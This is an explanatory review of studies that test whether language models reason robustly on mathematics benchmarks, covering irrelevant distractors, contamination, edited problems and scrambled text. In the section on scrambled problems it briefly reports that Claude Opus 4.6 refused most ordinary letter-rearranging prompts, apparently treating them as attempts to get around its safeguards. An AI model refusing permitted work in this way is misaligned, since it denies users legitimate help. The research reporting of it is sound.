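The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 65%", is in percentage points and is consistent with Phi-3-mini's score of 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set.

Chance cannot explain drops this large. Larger numbers cannot either, because both sets of problems come from the same templates. Added length is also not a good explanation. When the same team added two clauses that changed the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points and o1-preview's did not fall. Adding one sentence that did not affect the answer lowered their accuracy by 31.8 and 15.3 points, respectively. The two reasoning models in the table did better than most, but their accuracy still fell despite their long chains of thought.

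### Solved examples that did not help

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to fix the failure by changing the eight solved examples in the prompt. In one experiment, all eight were versions of the test question with different numbers and without the irrelevant sentence, so the model saw the correct steps eight times and only had to repeat them. In the other experiment, the examples came from eight different GSM-NoOp questions, and each solution ignored the irrelevant sentence.

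Neither change clearly helped the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues focused on. With eight versions of the same question in the prompt, scores stayed within the normal variation between sets. With examples of ignoring a distractor, Llama3-8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred a deeper problem that examples cannot fix. However, some models that were weaker on the ordinary problems improved a great deal with eight versions of the same question, which limits that conclusion.

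The contrast with GSM-IC, where a single example with a distractor helped, may come from the kind of sentence added. Once an example has shown that problems can contain irrelevant details, a neighbour's bus ride is easy to recognise as irrelevant, but the small kiwis are part of the harvest that the question asks about.

### Whether the added facts were irrelevant

People usually mention a fact because it is relevant. Someone who asks how many kiwis Oliver has and mentions that five were small might mean that those five don't count. On this view, a model that subtracts them and answers 185 has made a reasonable guess about an unclear question, and the answer key is wrong.

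The published examples differ in how well they support this reply. In one, a café sells sourdough loaves at $9 and muffins at $3. The question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The answer key gives $60, which doesn't account for the donation, while o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items and gave $39. A careful person might do the same, since the donation is a condition in the question itself.

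In another problem, Liam buys 24 erasers that now cost $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper at $19. The question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off everything and gave $261.90. This question states which prices apply, so it can't sensibly be read as asking for last year's.

An independent replication in March 2026 tried to measure how much ambiguity contributes. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, and the paper does not explain how its team wrote or checked the added sentences, so the replicators made their own. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each of the 100 templates, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 add a plausible but irrelevant numerical statement to each, with the three published examples as a guide. After they discarded malformed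 questions, 945 remained.

The replicators tested Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper appeared. On the 945 questions, accuracy fell almost as much as in the original paper. The replicators then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to label each added statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant, and kept only the 117 labelled truly irrelevant. The table paraphrases some of the statements they kept and some they removed.

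| Kept as truly irrelevant | Removed as ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Orders of 50 or more anchors get 15% off (the order is smaller) | Three of Qasim's baskets turned out to be worth two points, not three |
| Luis took three unpaid days off in February (the question is about a later total) | Last month the items were on sale for €12 each |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | Last season the same bags held 8 kg each |

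On the 117 questions, the three models scored at most about 2 percentage points lower with distractors than without, and no difference was distinguishable from zero. Better models cannot explain this result, because GPT-4o is one of the three and its large drop also disappeared. The replicators conclude that models use the added facts when a reasonable solver might, and otherwise ignore them.

This is strong evidence against the crude form of the shortcut, in which a model uses every number in the problem. All the retained statements were meant to be numerical, so a model that did this would have failed on them too. The models also did not routinely apply a discount just because the text mentioned one, since the anchors required them to check the condition against the size of the order. The o3 result from Sun and colleagues is consistent with this, as adding an unrelated sentence with a number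 caused a loss of under 2 pp.

The evidence on the removed questions is much weaker. Some were plainly faulty, since reclassifying a basket changes the score. But the audit also removed a statement about last month's price, which doesn't affect today's bill, while keeping one about days off in February, which don't affect a later total. Liam's inflation problem, among the clearest errors the original paper reports, resembles the removed price statement. An audit this strict may have discarded many of the tempting but unambiguous distractors that GSM-NoOp was designed to use.

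The audit may also be biased because the auditor, GPT-5.5, was itself a language model. If language models share a tendency to treat any nearby fact as relevant, GPT-5.5 would tend to label a statement ambiguous whenever it would mislead other models. Its labels would then match their errors even if no human reader saw any ambiguity. Having people solve the 828 removed questions would distinguish this shared tendency from real ambiguity.

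Claude Opus also audited the statements and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is low, but two auditors who keep such different shares could not score above about 0.40 on the choice between keeping and removing. If the published kappa refers to that choice, Opus also kept roughly 100 of the 117 statements that GPT-5.5 kept, and the auditors differed mainly in strictness. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's labels, though Opus had written the statements and was one of the models tested.

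With only 117 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 percentage points for a model with a true accuracy of 95%. A real fall of 4 or 5 points could therefore easily go unnoticed, but a fall of 30 points could not.

Ambiguity also doesn't explain well why giving the models examples failed to help. A solver should be able to learn how to read the ninth problem from eight examples whose solutions ignore the added fact, but Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did not improve. However, these are small models from 2024 and may be bad at picking up a convention from examples. Nobody has published the same experiment for the models in the replication.

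### Distractors placed in a graph: GSM-DC

Another way to avoid the dispute is to build each problem so that the added facts cannot affect the answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark called GSM-DC. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. A program picks out the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, then adds other quantities that may depend on the chain but never affect it. Finally, it turns the whole graph into sentences.

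In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of Meat Markets. All arithmetic is modulo 5 to keep the numbers small, so only the remainder after division by 5 counts. There are 4 Zion Markets, and four times 4 is 16, so the answer is 1. The text also states that the Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets, and that the number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus is the sum of the Arts Campus's T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park's Zion Markets and the Arts Campus's Meat Markets. Neither fact affects the number of Meat Markets.

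Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. The prompt contained five solved examples and a section that spelled out the relevant dependencies. Under the main measure, step accuracy, a solution passed only if every equation was correct and used only quantities already defined.

On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Distractors did more harm in problems with more steps. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors, and for Grok-3-Beta they estimate δ at 0.11 with two steps and 0.49 with five. The five-step estimate can't hold all the way from one distractor to fifteen, because it would multiply the initial error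 rate of 57% by nearly four, giving a rate above 100%.

Ambiguity cannot explain these drops, because the question names one quantity and the text defines it exactly. It is less clear that the models reached wrong answers. Final-answer accuracy also declined but stayed relatively high, so many solutions that failed the step check must have ended with the right answer. Guessing would account for some of these, since arithmetic modulo 5 allows only five answers. A solution also fails a second measure, path accuracy, if it calculates an unneeded quantity, even if it never uses the result. A person might well do the same while exploring a complicated problem.

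A problem with fifteen distractors is also much longer than a problem with one, and its wording is unlike that of ordinary school problems. The low scores with a single distractor suggest that the format itself was hard. Unfamiliarity probably contributed, because a small model the team trained on problems with many distractors did much better on them. Yang and colleagues do not present any of the six models as a reasoning model, so GSM-DC does not show how much a long chain of thought would help.

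### Reasoning models and longer irrelevant text

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, all built to reason at length. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven existing tests of document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears in four forms: alone, with a random document, with a random chat log, and with a "hard negative", a text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These distractors are much longer than the remark about Oliver's five kiwis, and the random documents and chats have nothing to do with the question.

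The abstract reports drops of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. That figure comes from the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average over the eleven tests fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives, a relative fall of 80.6%. This average is a harmonic mean, which very low scores dominate, and the model's score on one of the tool-use tests fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its arithmetic mean fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, the published relative fall is 38.3%.

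Only one of the eleven tests, the 2025 AIME, is purely mathematical. It is an American competition for strong secondary-school students. The table gives the AIME scores in percent.

| Model | Question alone | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 73.3 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
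| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 56.0 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 26.7 |

Most of these drops are far smaller than the headline figure. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of 3 or 4 percentage points is about one problem. Still, every model did worse with every kind of distractor. Nobody could reasonably think that an unrelated document changes a competition problem, so ambiguity does not explain why these reasoning models were distracted.

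That reason may not be a shortcut about numbers. A model should be more likely to use the contents of a text written to resemble the question than those of a random document, yet the similar text did less harm to both Gemini models and to gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the clear exception, with a loss of 34.6 percentage points. Faulty distractors probably did not cause that loss, since they would have affected the other models too.

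Over a wider set of questions, Lee and colleagues grouped the distractors by how similar they were to the question. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and chains of thought grew longer. Longer distractors did not lengthen the output, so the models apparently used the extra steps to work out whether the similar text mattered. In a separate test on simple arithmetic problems with misleading additions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave more weight to the distractor's words when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Attending to the distractor may have caused the errors, or the model may have attended more to all of the text when it was already failing to solve the problem.

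## Memorised answers and memorised methods: GSM1k and MATH-Perturb

A model can memorise the answer to a problem in its training data, which is a result of contamination. It can also memorise a method and link it to the way the problem looks, which is a shortcut.

GSM1k (2024) consists of newly written school maths problems. Such problems can reveal whether a model has memorised answers, but not whether it has memorised a method that still works on them. Detecting a misapplied method requires changing a problem so that the original method no longer works. MATH-Perturb (2025) does this by making small edits to competition problems.

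### New problems in the style of GSM8K

Every problem in GSM-Symbolic was a version of an old one, so a model could still benefit from having seen the original. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, avoided this by having people write new problems to match GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps and, without using a language model, wrote a new one that took as many.

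A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Only 1,419 of the 2,108 drafts passed. The new answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, so the team removed problems until the answers in the two sets were of similar size, which left 1,205 problems. This matching should reduce the effect of larger numbers, which complicate the results of GSM-Symbolic.

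The team checked in three ways that GSM1k matches GSM8K. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for picking out the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a timed test, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models too old to have been contaminated by GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets. The last check is weak, though, because such models probably solve very few of these problems.

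Among the newer models, the largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8 percentage points. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so chance does not explain a gap this large. Almost every model in Microsoft's Phi family and in Mistral's family did better on GSM8K, whatever its size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed a weaker version of this pattern. The strongest models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, scored about the same on both sets. Several Claude models did slightly better on the new problems, which may be a little easier.

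Even models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it, about as much as Llama2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters, so stored answers can't account for most of its score. Phi-2 lost more on GSM-Symbolic (11.6 points in the published table), even though those problems are much closer to the originals. If stored answers were the only cause, the two losses should be about equal. The difference is consistent with the arithmetic trouble that the re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic found in Phi-2, but the GSM-Symbolic figure is uncertain because it depends on only 100 original problems.

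Zhang and colleagues consider two reasons why the strongest models have no clear gap. The developers may have been more careful to keep GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have seen it but solve new problems just as well. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A strong model also has less room for a gap, because one that solves 95% of unseen problems can gain at most 5 points from memorised answers.

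### Whether the gap comes from stored text

If a model has stored part of GSM8K, it should find the text of those problems unusually probable. Zhang and colleagues measured this for each problem with

(1/c) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the problem's i-th token, p is the probability that the model gives this token after reading the ones before it, and c is the number of characters in the problem. Dividing by c allows a comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The closer the value is to zero, the more readily the model would reproduce the text.

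Models with larger gaps between the two tests tended to have higher log-likelihoods per character, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). Each additional point of gap was associated with an increase of 0.012 per character, which makes the exact text of a 200-character problem about 11 times as probable. The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation itself 0.6. With this p-value, a correlation of 0.6 would imply a comparison of only about 13 models, so 0.36 is more likely to be the correlation.

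Several models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22b has the lowest value and its instruction-tuned version has the highest, yet their gaps are similar. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, has one of the largest gaps but a fairly low value. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward signal carried information about GSM8K solutions even if the problems never appeared in training. The Llemma models, whose training data are public, were trained on a few GSM8K problems and assign the text a high probability, but have almost no gap.

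A gap can also arise without the model memorising any test problems, if developers train on problems that resemble a benchmark or release whichever version of a model scores best on it. GSM1k therefore measures how much a GSM8K score overstates a model's ability on similar problems, but doesn't show why. The team kept the new problems private and promised to publish them by June 2025, so recent models may have been trained on them.

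### Completing a problem from its opening

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for memorised problems more directly. They studied Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, mainly on MATH-500. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, a public collection of American secondary-school competition problems graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5.

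The team gave models only the first part of each problem and let them continue. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the original question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Nothing in the prompt suggests 2²⁴. Llama3.1-8B continued with an unrelated question about divisors.

The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after reading the first 60% of it.

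| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With only this much of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen's rate was 2.0% on LiveMathBench, whose problems were newer than the model. Lucky guesses and predictable wording therefore explain very little of its MATH-500 result, and contamination is almost certain.

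A model that can recite a problem may still be able to solve it, so these figures don't show how much of Qwen's ordinary MATH-500 score comes from memory. To test the models on complete problems they could not have seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps grew, as expected of a model that makes some calculation errors and has not memorised the answers.

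Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score even when it rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues got the same result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but random rewards did not help a Llama model. On the randomly generated arithmetic problems, only rewards for correct answers steadily improved Qwen's performance. The team concluded that random rewards had merely made it easier for the model to retrieve what it had stored.

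The test's chat format had lowered Qwen's starting score, and much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to the level it reached without that format. Long arithmetic expressions also differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, so the contrast doesn't prove that memory made the difference. The completion test is stronger evidence of memorisation. Its results make MATH-500 a poor baseline for these models, because a fall from an inflated score can look like a failure to reason.

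### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested memorised methods by changing one of the usual assumptions behind a familiar task. They gave these "counterfactual tasks" to GPT-4 and other models of the time. One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten.

In base 10, 45 + 38 is 83, but in base 9 it is 84. There, 5 + 8 is thirteen, which is one nine and four, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8. A model that understands carrying only has to carry at nine instead of ten, whereas one that has learned how sums in base 10 usually come out would answer 83.

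The models could often do the changed tasks, but they consistently did worse on them than on the usual versions, which suggests that part of their skill was specific to the familiar conditions. But base 9 is rare, and even a person who understands carrying would make more mistakes in it than in base 10. These tasks also state the new rule, whereas a model solving a competition problem has to work out for itself whether a familiar method applies.

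### Small edits that defeat the method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, built this kind of test from 279 problems at level 5, the hardest level in MATH. Twelve doctoral students wrote two edited versions of each problem. The original method still worked after the simple edit but not after the hard edit. Both edits were as small as possible, and both changed the answer so that a model could not succeed by repeating the old one.

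Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about the range of a function, which is the set of values that y can take. The original function is

y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1).

The numerator factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), so the function equals x + 2 wherever it is defined. It is undefined at x = −1, where x + 2 would be 1. The range is therefore every number except 1.

The simple edit changes the denominator to x + 2. The same factoring leaves y = x + 1 with a gap at x = −2, so the range is every number except −1.

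The hard edit changes the denominator to x, so nothing cancels, and dividing each term gives y = x + 3 + 2/x. The sum x + 2/x has a minimum of 2√2 for positive x (at x = √2) and a maximum of −2√2 for negative x (at x = −√2). The range is therefore all numbers up to 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17) and all numbers from 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83) upward.

GPT-4o rewrote the new function correctly. It noted that y goes to infinity in both directions and that x cannot be 0, but answered that the range is every number except 0. It had followed the old routine of looking for a forbidden x and leaving out a single value. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and finding the values of y for which the resulting quadratic equation has an allowed solution is a more general method that solves all three versions. A hard edit therefore makes a particular method fail, and a model that had learned the general method could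 still use it unchanged.

This illustration mistakenly gives the excluded values of y in the two easier versions as −1 and −2, which are the excluded values of x. If GPT-4o gave the answers printed there, it got all three versions wrong.

### Results for 18 models

The team tested 18 models from 2024 or earlier. It had them write out their steps but did not let them run code, because a short search program can solve many of the problems. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the models.

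| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Fall from simple to hard (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash-thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 12.9 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 21.5 |
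| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 |

Huang and colleagues report drops of 10 to 25 percentage points. That range describes the drop from simple to hard edits for 17 of the 18 models. From the original problems to the hard edits, the drops range from 5.4 to 31.5 points. With 279 problems in each set, the standard error of o1-mini's drop is at most about 3 points, so chance is not a plausible cause.

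MetaMath is the exception because it had already lost most of its score on the simple edits. MATH has a training part and a test part, and the 279 problems come from both. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the problems from the training part but only 7.3% of their simple edits. On problems from the test part, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the simple edits. It had evidently memorised answers, or whole solutions, that no longer worked once a few numbers changed. Llama-3.1-8B shows a weaker version of the same pattern, falling from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems and rising slightly, from 24.4% to 26.1%, on the test problems.

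The strongest models show little sign of this. o1-preview scored the same on the simple edits as on the originals, and o1-mini scored slightly higher. Stored answers to the originals therefore don't fully explain their lower scores on the hard edits.

### How many errors came from the old method

To find out whether models had applied the old method, Huang and colleagues looked at problems that a model had solved in at least one of the easier versions but failed after the hard edit. They counted an error as memorisation if the model had kept the original problem's assumptions, method or question. From 20 errors, apparently for each model, they estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

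In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table, three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the solver must find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle must therefore present second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

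Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. When the team asked the question 20 times, the model was right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. Falling back on the old condition was therefore one of several tendencies, even on a problem the team had chosen as an example.

Another example shows that the count includes more than misapplied methods. The original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy an equation, and the edited version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest. o1-mini sometimes solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, n = 10 and n = 13, instead of only the smaller one. It did this in a quarter of its 20 attempts and made no other type of mistake. It may have been remembering the original question, but it could also have read the new one carelessly.

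Such errors may explain roughly half of the drop for both o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though these estimates are very rough. o1-mini solved an easier version but failed the hard one for 56 of the 279 problems. If 40% of these failures came from memorisation, they lowered its score by about 8 percentage points, out of a total fall of 16.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 115 such failures, and 25% of them comes to about 10 points. The 40% for o1-mini is based on 8 errors out of 20, so the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Huang and colleagues also say that memorisation often occurred together with other mistakes, so a model without it might still have failed some of these problems.

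The team also counted wrong answers that matched the original problem's answer, a measure that needs no judgement by a reader. For o1-mini, 9 of its 60 errors on the hard edits matched, and none of its 14 errors on the simple edits did. For most of the other models, less than 10% of errors on the hard edits matched. This count misses many cases in which a model reuses the old method, because that method usually gives a new wrong answer when applied to new numbers, as it did when GPT-4o excluded 0 from the range.

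Huang and colleagues expect memorisation to become the next bottleneck as models improve, because it causes a larger share of stronger models' errors. However, that share can grow while the number of memorisation errors falls. By the estimates above, o1-mini made about 22 such errors and the weaker Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 29.

### Whether the edited problems were simply harder

The other half of the drop may have little to do with shortcuts, because the hard edits also made the problems harder. The students were told to produce problems that need deeper understanding and more advanced skills. Common edits raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for trial and error. Sun and colleagues also observe that these edits make the problems somewhat more complex to solve.

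The simple edits control for part of this, by showing that new numbers, new answers and slightly different wording barely lower the best models' accuracy. Both kinds of edit also stay close to the original text. When the team used a standard similarity measure to search for each edited problem's original, the right one nearly always ranked first, even for the hard edits. But neither check measures how difficult the new method is. The paper gives no human scores for the hard versions, and no model scores for equally difficult problems that don't resemble familiar ones. A model that used no shortcuts could still lose some accuracy on this test, and how much is unknown.

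The drop in the average score is therefore weak evidence for shortcuts. The wrong solutions are better evidence, since greater difficulty alone doesn't explain why a model would answer 1/12 to the new question about the presenters. Together, the score drop and the wrong solutions support the conclusion that these models sometimes apply a familiar method without checking that it fits, but they don't establish how often this happens.

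Huang and colleagues tried to elicit the effect by putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This should help a model with a simple edit but could mislead it on a hard one. Adding them raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 58.4% to 83.2% on the simple edits and from 38.7% to 49.5% on the hard ones. o1-mini stayed at 78.5% on the hard edits because it solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved.

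The team takes the newly failed problems as evidence that the example misled the models. But o1-mini's answers vary between attempts, so some would have changed without any example, and random variation would also produce about equal numbers of changes in each direction. Running the test twice with the same prompt would have shown how many changes to expect by chance. The team did try an unrelated example from the same subject, with which o1-mini scored 76.0% and Claude 40.9%. Both did better with the original problem, so it helped them more than any misleading effect hurt them.

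### Larger open-weight models

In January 2026, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues published scores for newer models on the hard edits in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. The table shows the scores of four instruction-tuned models in percent. Two programs graded the same answers and often disagreed about whether an answer in mathematical notation matched the key.

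| Model | MATH-500, first grader | Hard edits, first grader | MATH-500, second grader | Hard edits, second grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.2 | 77.8 | 89.4 | 77.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 94.2 | 76.3 | 88.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0 | 39.8 | 84.4 | 68.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 59.8 | 22.2 | 56.8 | 26.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 fell by about 17 and 18 points according to the first grader, close to o1-mini's fall a year earlier. But the newer falls are measured from MATH-500 scores, unlike o1-mini's. The hard edits come only from level 5 problems, mostly in the training part of MATH, although Munjal and colleagues describe them as modified MATH-500 problems. MATH-500 covers all five levels, so models should score lower on the hard edits even if the editing had no effect. Some models may also have inflated MATH-500 scores because they have seen the problems, as Qwen2.5 had.

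The choice of grader matters almost as much as the choice of model. Qwen3-14B lost 38 points under one grading program and 16 under the other. Each model also had 20 attempts at every problem and needed only one correct answer, so these scores are not directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues. Large models from 2025 still failed about a quarter of the hard edits under these conditions, but the scores do not show that shortcuts caused the failures.

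The paper's main question was whether instruction tuning improves reasoning or only teaches surface patterns. On GSM8K without solved examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% and the tuned version 58.2%. With eight solved examples, the scores were 95.4% and 91.5%. On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, the base version also did better for six of eight models. However, two different small base models have identical scores in six of the seven MedCalc categories, so the MedCalc table may contain a copying error.

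Munjal and colleagues infer that instruction-tuned models depend more on the form of the prompt than base models do, but their procedure gave the base models an advantage. Each of a base model's 20 attempts began with a different token, which varied the solutions. The tuned models ran with very little randomness, so their 20 attempts must often have been nearly the same, and extra attempts helped them less. The tuned models also had to put their answers in a fixed format, while another language model extracted the base models' answers. The paper gives no base-model scores on the hard edits, so it can't show whether instruction tuning makes a model more likely to apply an old method where it no longer works.

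## The same problem reworded or scrambled: the Robust Reasoning Benchmark

The hard edits in MATH-Perturb changed both the mathematics and the text. Other researchers change only the text, either scrambling it until it no longer looks like a word problem or rewording it as a teacher might. Scrambling reduces accuracy much more, but rewording is the better test for shortcuts, because a model that can't read a problem fails before it chooses a method.

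### Scrambling a problem and supplying the key

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambles problems from the 2024 AIME in 13 ways. The numbers, conditions and answers stay the same, and a program can undo each change exactly. The prompt explains the scrambling rule in plain English and tells the model to restore the original text before solving the problem.

Take the problem "Find the sum of 12 and 39", whose answer is 51. One of the changes spells every word backwards, which gives "dniF eht mus fo 21 dna 93". A model that restored the words but not the numbers would answer 114. Another change writes the text into a grid, down the first column, up the second, down the third and so on. With dots for spaces, the same problem becomes:

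```
Fsuan
i.m.d
ne.2.
dho13
.tf.9
```

Other changes reverse the order of words or sentences, mix two problems word by word or letter by letter, or insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Some replace words with substitutes that the prompt defines.

Of the eight reasoning models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy, 10% or less on average. The five open-weight models did much worse. Qwen3-30B lost 47% on average, and Nemotron-7B, a small Nvidia model, lost more than half. These percentages seem to be relative to each model's original accuracy, since some models lost 100% on particular changes. For example, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved nothing when the benchmark mixed two problems letter by letter.

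Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost over 40%, mainly because it refused most prompts that required rearranging letters. Refusals earned no credit, so the average is weak evidence of whether Claude could have solved these problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around them.

Answers that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens also counted as failures. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems, so it probably often reached the limit. Qwen3-30B averaged only 13,000 tokens on the vertical grid and solved 1% of the problems, so the limit can't explain most of its failures there.

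### A failure to read

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the weaker models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. Their results fit the simpler explanation that the models often couldn't recover the original problem. A common word is often a single token, but scrambling breaks it into unusual fragments or single letters, which the model has to put back in order.

The two snake-shaped grids support this explanation. The horizontal grid alternates rows written left to right with rows written right to left, so half the rows remain readable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on it and Qwen3-30B scored 16%. On the vertical grid, which separates neighbouring letters, Gemini fell to 65% and Qwen to about 1%. Both grids contain the same problems, so the difference must come from decoding. All the models also did relatively well on the "not not" insertions and the defined substitutes, which leave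 the text readable.

Asking the models only to return the restored text would test this directly. If a model restored a problem perfectly but solved it less often than the original, the scrambling would have affected its reasoning as well. Even that wouldn't demonstrate a shortcut, because the long decoding might interfere with the mathematics.

### Several problems in one prompt

In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues tried to separate decoding from reasoning. They gave the models several unscrambled AIME problems in one prompt, told them that the problems were unrelated, and scored only the last one. All five open-weight models and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed little or no decline. Because of the cost, the researchers tested the three proprietary models only on a single problem and on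 a series of four.

The proposed cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The attention weights add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so finished problems always have some influence. Suppose the current problem has 5,000 tokens and the earlier ones have 15,000, and each earlier token scores 3 lower than each current token. Each earlier token then gets about 5% of the weight of a current one, but together the earlier tokens receive about 13% of the attention. Golikov and colleagues argue that earlier work therefore interferes with new reasoning, and that future models should be able to remove it.

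This calculation shows how interference could arise, but not whether it caused the errors. A model may attend to old working without using it. Models might also put less effort into each problem when they have several to solve, or do badly because they rarely saw such prompts in training. Golikov and colleagues claim that dense attention is a fundamental limit, but it is then unclear why GPT-5.4 and Gemini held up, unless they work differently internally.

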